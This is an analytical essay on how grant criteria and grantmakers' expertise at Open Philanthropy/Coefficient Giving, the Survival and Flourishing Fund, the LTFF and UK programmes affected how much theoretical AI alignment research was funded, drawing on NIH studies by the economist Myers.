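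The dates fit such a chain reasonably well. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Open Philanthropy limited its call to deep learning in 2021, and most of the growth in papers came after the awards. The LessWrong compiler similarly suggests that donors stopped finding agent foundations persuasive once large networks looked like the likely route to powerful AI, but presents such causal explanations as interpretation, not as findings.

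Open Philanthropy's advisers were already judging MIRI's work by its relevance to deep learning in 2016, so the idea can't have come from GPT-3. Language models may have led Open Philanthropy to turn an opinion that allowed exceptions, such as MIRI, into a rule for an open call. Researchers also influenced funders. Cotra's proposal for experiments on large models, which came before the call, drew on experiments that OpenAI had already done.

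Dates don't distinguish the 40 people in the example from the 20, because both groups move after the models improve. The call could come before the papers and still have no effect, if funders rewrote it and researchers changed subject independently in response to the same models. Measuring the effect of the criteria alone would require comparing similar researchers who had the same technology but different chances of funding. Nobody has done this for alignment, but an economist has done something like it for medicine.

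### The price of a new subject

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists respond when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks for research on a particular topic. Most NIH applicants propose their own ideas. The agency also sets aside money, usually $2 million to $3 million per call, for narrow topics such as brain tumours in children (Myers 2019, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*).

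Myers paired scientists with calls, about 20 million pairs in all, and recorded who applied to what. For each pair he also measured how closely the call matched the scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to rare terms that appeared in both. The average chance that a given scientist would answer a given call was about one in 1,800. He then estimated an equation of this form:

chance of applying = a + b × similarity + c × money available − d × expected rivals

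The ratio of b to c measures how much familiarity matters relative to money. In one version of the model, a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's past work raised her chance of applying about four times as much as one standard deviation more money did. Leaving competitors out of the model would underestimate the appeal of money, because larger sums draw more of them.

In a draft abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimates that it takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist's research by one standard deviation. That is a small change. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys, testing a dengue vaccine on the same species would be an unusually close next project, while testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about average. She would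 have to expect four times the funding to choose the HIV relative over dengue. For a change of 30%, which is common in the data, she would have to expect about $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its usual grants.

Funding calls mostly attract people who are already close to the topic. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists most similar to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile of similarity.

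Myers also tested whether the money changed what the winners did. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. In 2019 he wrote that both effects faded after four to five years, but his lecture slides for *The Economics of Science* (Myers, 2023) describe the changes of direction as persistent. If the earlier account is right, a funder that wanted a lasting change would have to keep paying.

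By these standards, Open Philanthropy's 2021 call was small, with awards averaging about $600,000 per person. If computer science professors are as hard to draw to new topics as medical researchers, that money would have attracted people who already worked on deep learning and persuaded few specialists in the logic of self-modifying agents to switch.

But Open Philanthropy probably needed to pay less than the NIH for each change of subject. It asked for work on neural networks when the rest of machine learning was already moving that way, whereas NIH staff told Myers that they used calls to fill gaps, often on topics scientists had neglected.

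### Why alignment researchers may be easier to move

A medical researcher who dislikes an NIH call for proposals can submit her own idea to the agency's open competition, and many medical researchers have a university salary whether or not they win a grant. An independent alignment researcher had far fewer choices. Open Philanthropy dominated philanthropic funding for alignment and also helped finance the Long-Term Future Fund. A theorist whose work didn't fit Open Philanthropy's calls could still try the Survival and Flourishing Fund or a private donor, but if she lost a grant, she might have lost her whole income.

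Job security also affects how researchers use grants. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) asked academics how hypothetical grants with randomly chosen terms would change their research. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. This raises a doubt about Benson-Tilsen's proposal that funders support newcomers for two years or more, since a newcomer with no job to return to might still choose a safe project. But longer and larger grants made the surveyed researchers care less about speed, so they might still relieve the "paper grind".

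Changing subjects also costs less in alignment than in a laboratory science. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while many alignment experiments need only a computer and paid access to a model. Myers knew of no grant intended simply to help a scientist change her laboratory's focus, but alignment funders have often paid for people to change fields, through MATS and through Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI for retraining.

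More importantly, Myers studied scientists who had already published and so had a subject to leave. The technical safety field roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so about half or more of the people in it in 2025 had arrived within the previous three years. Many of them would have had no alignment research to abandon, and a funder could influence their first choice of subject for much less than it would cost to get an established scientist to switch, though the NIH estimates don't measure how much less.

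Persuading committed theorists to switch could take more money than persuading medical researchers. Myers's estimates reflect scientists' preferences as well as their equipment and training, and a theorist who believes that experiments on current models won't prevent a catastrophe may refuse to run them for any grant. If funders then stopped supporting her, she would be more likely to leave alignment than to become an experimenter. Grant criteria could therefore change the field mainly by affecting who entered and who left, with very few people switching from theory to experiments.

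## How theory fared under funders with different rules

Several funders with different rules have supported alignment research at the same time. Their applicants used the same language models, heard the same forecasts and could apply for the same company jobs. If grant criteria hold theory back, theorists should have done better under funders whose criteria suited them. This comparison is rough because the funders also had different judges and applicants, but no economist has studied alignment researchers the way Myers studied medical scientists.

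### How one keen judge can fund a theorist

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks each Recommender to draw a curve for every applicant, showing how much good each extra dollar would do. In a reply to *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, someone familiar with the software explains that the curves can never rise, so a Recommender cannot value a later dollar to an applicant more than an earlier one. An algorithm then allocates money for each Recommender in turn, to the applicant for whom that Recommender's curve is highest (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The Recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves until the last meeting.

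Suppose three Recommenders direct $60,000 each. Ada values a theorist's first dollar at 10 points and a benchmark team's first dollar at 4, with both values falling steadily to zero at $100,000. The other two see no value in funding the theorist and back the benchmark team. Ada funds the theorist until another dollar there is worth only 4 points. That happens at $60,000, so she gives the theorist her whole budget.

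A committee that averages votes, as Open Philanthropy's did, would have given the theorist less. If each of the three divided the whole $180,000, Ada would assign the theorist about $94,000, the point at which she values another dollar equally for either applicant. The other two would assign nothing, so the theorist would receive the average, about $31,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intended this effect. Its *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) explains that the process generally favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that excite everyone. In that round, any Recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, but the funder could still make the grant. Nothing in SFF's accounts of the process requires experiments or milestones, and SFF tells its assessors that they may support work outside its funders'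 stated priorities.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also chose judges who knew the subject. Its *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists Scott Garrabrant, who developed Cartesian frames at MIRI, as a Recommender. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon of MIRI were Recommenders in 2025. If theorists did better at SFF, the reason could be its rules, its judges or both.

### What SFF paid for

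The table shows what SFF expected to pay theorists in six of its 11 main rounds between 2019 and 2025, in thousands of dollars. The third column lists groups that mix theory with experiments, and the Topos Institute, which does abstract mathematics that is only partly about AI. The lower percentage in each range counts only the second column as theory, and the higher one also counts the third.

| Round | Theorists and theory groups | Mixed or mathematical groups | Share of the round |
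|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | MIRI 543 | Topos Institute 295 | 15–23% |
| Early 2021 | None | None | 0% |
| Late 2021 | None | Topos Institute 450 | 0–5% |
| Late 2023 | Orthogonal 713, James Payor 266, Jha 100 | Timaeus 455, Topos Institute 70 | 5–8% |
| 2024 | Alignment Research Center 197, Sam Eisenstat 103 | Timaeus 343, Topos Institute 213, Simplex 74 | 2–5% |
| 2025 | Eisenstat 593, Wentworth 258, Agent Foundations Field Network 244, David Lorell 230, Payor 210, CORAL 140 | Timaeus 276, Topos Institute 220 | 5–6% |

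The late 2023 figures include Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme whose largest funder was also Jaan Tallinn. The table leaves out the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), some of whose research was theoretical. CHAI received $779,000 in late 2020, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $898,000 for Andrew Critch's work there. The table also excludes MIRI's grants in 2024 and 2025, because MIRI had turned to policy by then. Adding the $1.6 million that SFF recommended for MIRI in 2025 would almost double the narrow count for that year.

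Theory's share of SFF funding fell after 2020, even though the fund had no obvious rule against theory. It fell mainly because MIRI received nothing in either 2021 round. MIRI was cutting back its research at the time and received its largest private gifts that spring, so it had little need for SFF money. This part of the decline fits the explanation that theorists changed their minds much better than the explanation that grant criteria drove the shift to experiments.

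From 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) money for theory went mostly to individuals and very small groups, who would have had the most trouble with Open Philanthropy's calls. Theorists received more from SFF in 2025 than in 2020, but SFF's total budget grew much faster. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* puts the late 2020 round at $3.6 million, about a tenth of the 2025 total.

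SFF still seems to have given theory a larger share of its money than Open Philanthropy did. On the wider count, theory received 6% of SFF's money in 2025. The $3.5 million of theoretical and partly theoretical grants identified at Open Philanthropy was less than 1% of the $409 million in grants that two of its funds published for that year. Both totals include policy and other catastrophic risks. The list of Open Philanthropy's theory grants is certainly incomplete, but even $13 million would have been only 3% of the total. Open Philanthropy probably still gave theory more money than SFF did.

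### Same applications, different panels

Comparing panels within SFF removes the difference in rules. In 2024 and 2025, SFF divided its Recommenders into a Main Track of six people, a Freedom Track of three and a Fairness Track of three. All three panels could consider every eligible application and used the same software.

In 2025 the Main Track gave 4% of its money to the theorists in the table's second column, the Freedom Track gave 5%, and the Fairness Track gave nothing. The tracks also supported different theory work. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), all of Eisenstat's $103,000 comes from the Freedom Track and all of Timaeus's $343,000 comes from the Main Track. If three other people had made up the Freedom Track, Eisenstat might have received nothing in 2024.

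Whether a theorist gets a grant can therefore depend on who the judges are, even when the written rules stay the same. The Fairness Track is weak evidence of this, since SFF set it up to look for something else. Recommenders also consider how much good an applicant's next dollar would do, so one panel may give nothing because another has already given enough.

Judges who understand theory don't necessarily favour it. The Main Track's three largest recommendations in 2025 went to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress ($1.53 million); SecureDNA, which works on biosecurity ($1.42 million); and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong ($1.25 million). SFF doesn't publish each judge's choices, but Soares, one of the six judges, had led agent foundations research and then lost faith in technical alignment.

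### Two other private funders

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) could pay one person to change fields. The LTFF's *May 2021* (2021) describes a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi, who had just finished a doctorate on the theory of distributed computing, for a year of independent alignment research. He was to collaborate with Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, who took no part in the vote on the grant. This is close to the kind of support critics want for newcomers, but one grant out of more than 820 can't show how often the LTFF gave such support.

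The LTFF is also a poor independent test because it shared money and staff with other funders. One of its grantmakers, Asya Bergal, worked for Open Philanthropy, though she wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *July 2021* (2021) that her views there were her own. Tallinn gave the LTFF $675,000 in SFF's first round of 2021. He gave it another $1,417,000 in the second, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). The LTFF's public reports are also incomplete because it made some grants anonymously and referred some applicants to private donors.

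plex thought the LTFF had good taste and was for a long time by far the best fund for individuals. By 2025 it was giving away little money, which plex guessed was mainly because Open Philanthropy had stopped supporting it. If so, Open Philanthropy's decisions also reduced what theorists could get from one of the few alternatives.

The FTX Future Fund did not last long enough to provide much evidence. Its $1.5 million grant for Lionel Levine's theoretical work shows that a large new funder was willing to back theory, but the fund collapsed before it had to decide whether to renew such grants.

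### Mathematics with a practical purpose

Britain has two public programmes with room for theory. One is Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science. The programme supports work on mathematical guarantees that an AI system stays within set limits. plex, who admits to knowing little about it, thinks ARIA is doing something fairly narrow reasonably well. Specialists can easily check a proof that a system obeys a precise specification, so a requirement that results be measurable would not rule it out.

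ARIA also backs the larger test, the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, using criteria that included feasibility, innovation and actionability. Its staff then worked with the shortlisted applicants on their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60.

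About one applicant in eight reached the shortlist, and six in ten of those received a grant. Most refusals therefore came at the first stage, before staff had helped applicants explain their ideas. Someone like Wentworth's Alice, who is still looking for the right question, would probably have failed the feasibility test at that stage. A mathematician with a specific theorem to prove would have had a much better chance, and the innovation test might have helped her.

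The successful projects include mathematics and learning theory, the study of what a system can learn from data. The institute's announcement doesn't define "actionability", but the word suggests that applicants had to show how someone could use their results. The announcement describes three projects, each with a practical use. Bergemann and Morris expect to give policymakers and developers tools for governing AI. Silverstein and Ganguli will test whether their training algorithm can steer models towards safer solutions. The third project, from the nonprofit LawZero, is a design for an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checking part to pursue its own goals as little as possible, to reduce the risk of deception.

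Theory projects therefore seem to have passed selection partly by promising practical use, at least among the projects the institute chose to advertise. Bergemann and Morris don't need to run an experiment to describe how their models would help a regulator, so for them actionability works more like a requirement to be relevant than a requirement to produce quick, checkable results.

The critics also had a different kind of theory in mind. plex wanted the project to support "deconfusion", MIRI's old aim, and worried that some of the project's priorities were merely fun for technical people or close to making AI more capable. The project had no focus area for agent foundations when plex reviewed it, so Wentworth's low opinion of government money may be justified for research like his. But the programme shows that a funder with practical tests can pay for mathematics.

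The project's judges may again have mattered as much as its criteria. The institute's Alignment Team ran the project, and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, has done theoretical work on debate. A team with that background can judge whether a theorem is promising without asking for an experiment.

### What happened when Jake Mendel joined

Open Philanthropy allows a comparison within one organization. In late 2024 it hired Jake Mendel, who by his own account had spent most of his time on "wacky theory math ideas". In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) wrote that he was the only candidate left when he got the offer, and that the job would have gone unfilled if he had refused.

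A fellow grantmaker replied that without Mendel the team would have made fewer grants for theory and interpretability, and those grants would have done less good. The colleague gave three reasons. Mendel wrote better descriptions of those subjects for the 2025 call and gave applicants better advice, so the team received stronger proposals. He could evaluate proposals faster and was more comfortable defending them, so the team made more grants in a wider range of subjects. He was also better at telling good proposals from bad ones.

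This account suggests that a lack of expertise was the obstacle, because interpretability benefited along with theory. Interpretability, the study of the inside of neural networks, produces experiments and measurements, and Open Philanthropy had been asking for it since 2021, so neither a measurability requirement nor a relevance criterion would have held it back. A shortage of people who understood the subject could have held back both.

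Mendel's description of the job supports this reading. He told critics that if the team wasn't funding something they wanted, there was a good chance the team lacked the time to think about it or "the right expertise to tell good proposals from bad". He also spent most of his time getting people to propose things. When the researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing for an experiment, Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger. Gross and Rajashree Agrawal eventually received $1 million for work on proving that software does what it should, and later founded a company, Theorem, to do that work.

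Expertise and rules are still hard to separate completely. Mendel helped write the theory section of the 2025 call, so his arrival changed the written criteria as well as how proposals were judged. His colleague's remark about defending grants also suggests an unwritten requirement that a theorist's proposal have someone inside Open Philanthropy who could argue for it. However, the colleague was encouraging people to apply for grantmaking jobs, which was a reason to emphasize how much one person can do. The team's budget also more than tripled in the same year, so grants for theory would probably have grown somewhat without Mendel.

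A commenter who is probably plex came to much the same view after publishing a critical post and then having three calls with Coefficient Giving's staff. The commenter thought the organization was capable of funding the work that pessimistic theorists value, but mostly didn't because few of its grantmakers understood the hard parts of alignment, although Mendel understood a fair amount. The commenter guessed that a single grantmaker with a deep understanding could roughly double the amount of money that was really well directed, and sent Coefficient Giving a list of about ten suitable people. Many of them were interested in regranting but didn't want to leave research.

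### Sequent

In June 2026, researchers from the British institute and Timaeus founded a nonprofit called Sequent because, they said at its launch, "alignment is not on track" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). Its founders include Irving, who leads it, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on singular learning theory at Timaeus.

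Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to pursue many lines of theory and experiment at once. One goal is an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that enough training and data will bring the chance of unsafe behaviour below any level people are willing to tolerate. Such a proof might not show whether that much training and data is affordable. The founders don't expect to prove this for neural networks as they are. They hope to prove it under simplifying assumptions about training, then run experiments to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

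The founders' case for funding theory depends partly on progress in AI, which had earlier given researchers a reason to leave theory for experiments. By 2026 language models could do useful mathematics, and the founders cite the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. They want AI systems to explore many research ideas at once. This will produce many mistakes, and they see proofs and experiments as two separate ways to catch them.

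Coefficient Giving, Resolution's only initial funder, confirmed a $160 million grant six weeks after the first conversation. The founders had wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million. A funder that required quick, checkable results from every project would probably not have moved this fast on a plan in which, by the founders' own account, every line of research could fail. But the plan included experiments, and the founders had unusually strong records. Irving, for example, had helped develop training on human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind. The grant therefore doesn't show that an unknown researcher with a purely theoretical plan would have been funded.

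Resolution has since brought agent foundations back into a large organization. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists the team's members as himself, Abram Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, and says they will continue research in the spirit of MIRI's old team. Their projects include studying how minds form concepts, working out when one agent should trust another, and developing better foundations for game theory. Gillen doubts the work will be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and thinks slowing the race towards it is generally a higher priority.

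Coefficient Giving's money will therefore indirectly support the kind of research for which its 2025 call set a high bar. Resolution gives its research directors a lot of freedom over what their teams study and whom they hire, so specialists make the choice that Open Philanthropy had said it might lack the expertise to make. The grant announcement doesn't mention agent foundations, and Coefficient Giving may have funded that work only as a small part of a grant it made mainly for other reasons.

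Smaller funders had supported some of these people first. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) traces Timaeus to a planned six-month project. Individual regranters gave it $143,000 in August 2023, and SFF added about $455,000 that autumn. Coefficient Giving made its two larger grants in 2025. Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland said the first grant let the group start months earlier. Eisenstat also had SFF's support before he joined Resolution. Letting individuals approve grants seems to have helped unusual projects begin, although Manifund chose Timaeus as an example because it succeeded.

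### Applicants and the supply of theorists

SFF could appear to favor theory more only because more theorists applied to it. If ten theorists are looking for money and eight expect Open Philanthropy to reject them, SFF will receive most of the applications even if both funders would judge them the same way.

SFF's Recommenders may also choose theory partly because Coefficient Giving doesn't. A commenter on Manifund's post recalled that some SFF grantmakers were less willing to fund a project if they thought Coefficient Giving would pay for it. SFF's higher share for theory would then partly reflect a division of labour between the two funders, and SFF might fund fewer theorists if Coefficient Giving funded more.

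A shortage of theorists would limit grants under any rules. SFF expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million in 2025 but recommended $34.3 million, so its budget was flexible. Yet the theorists in the second column received only about $1.7 million. Either few good theorists applied, or the Recommenders thought other work did more good. Payor and Eisenstat also each appear in two rounds in the table, and three of the five people on Resolution's new team had worked at MIRI. When the same people get a new funder, the field gains little theory that it didn't already have.

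Resolution's founders say a shortage of experienced researchers to start new groups is partly holding back funding. They admit they may make the shortage worse by hiring the same people everyone else wants. They don't plan to take on researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, though Gillen's team hopes to hire interns and junior staff later.

The supply of researchers looks less fixed outside agent foundations. More than 800 teams applied to the Alignment Project, and economists and physicists with secure university posts were among those who won grants. Mendel's colleague said many of the capable researchers he funded would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. Not all of them were theorists, but people with relevant mathematical skills seem to respond when a funder describes a problem they recognize.

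Past funding may also have contributed to the present shortage. Leading a theory group takes years of practice, so theorists with enough experience to lead one in 2026 needed support in the early 2020s. If funders turned away newcomers then, for whatever reason, a generous funder would find few people to hire now, and the shortage would look like evidence that money had never been the problem.
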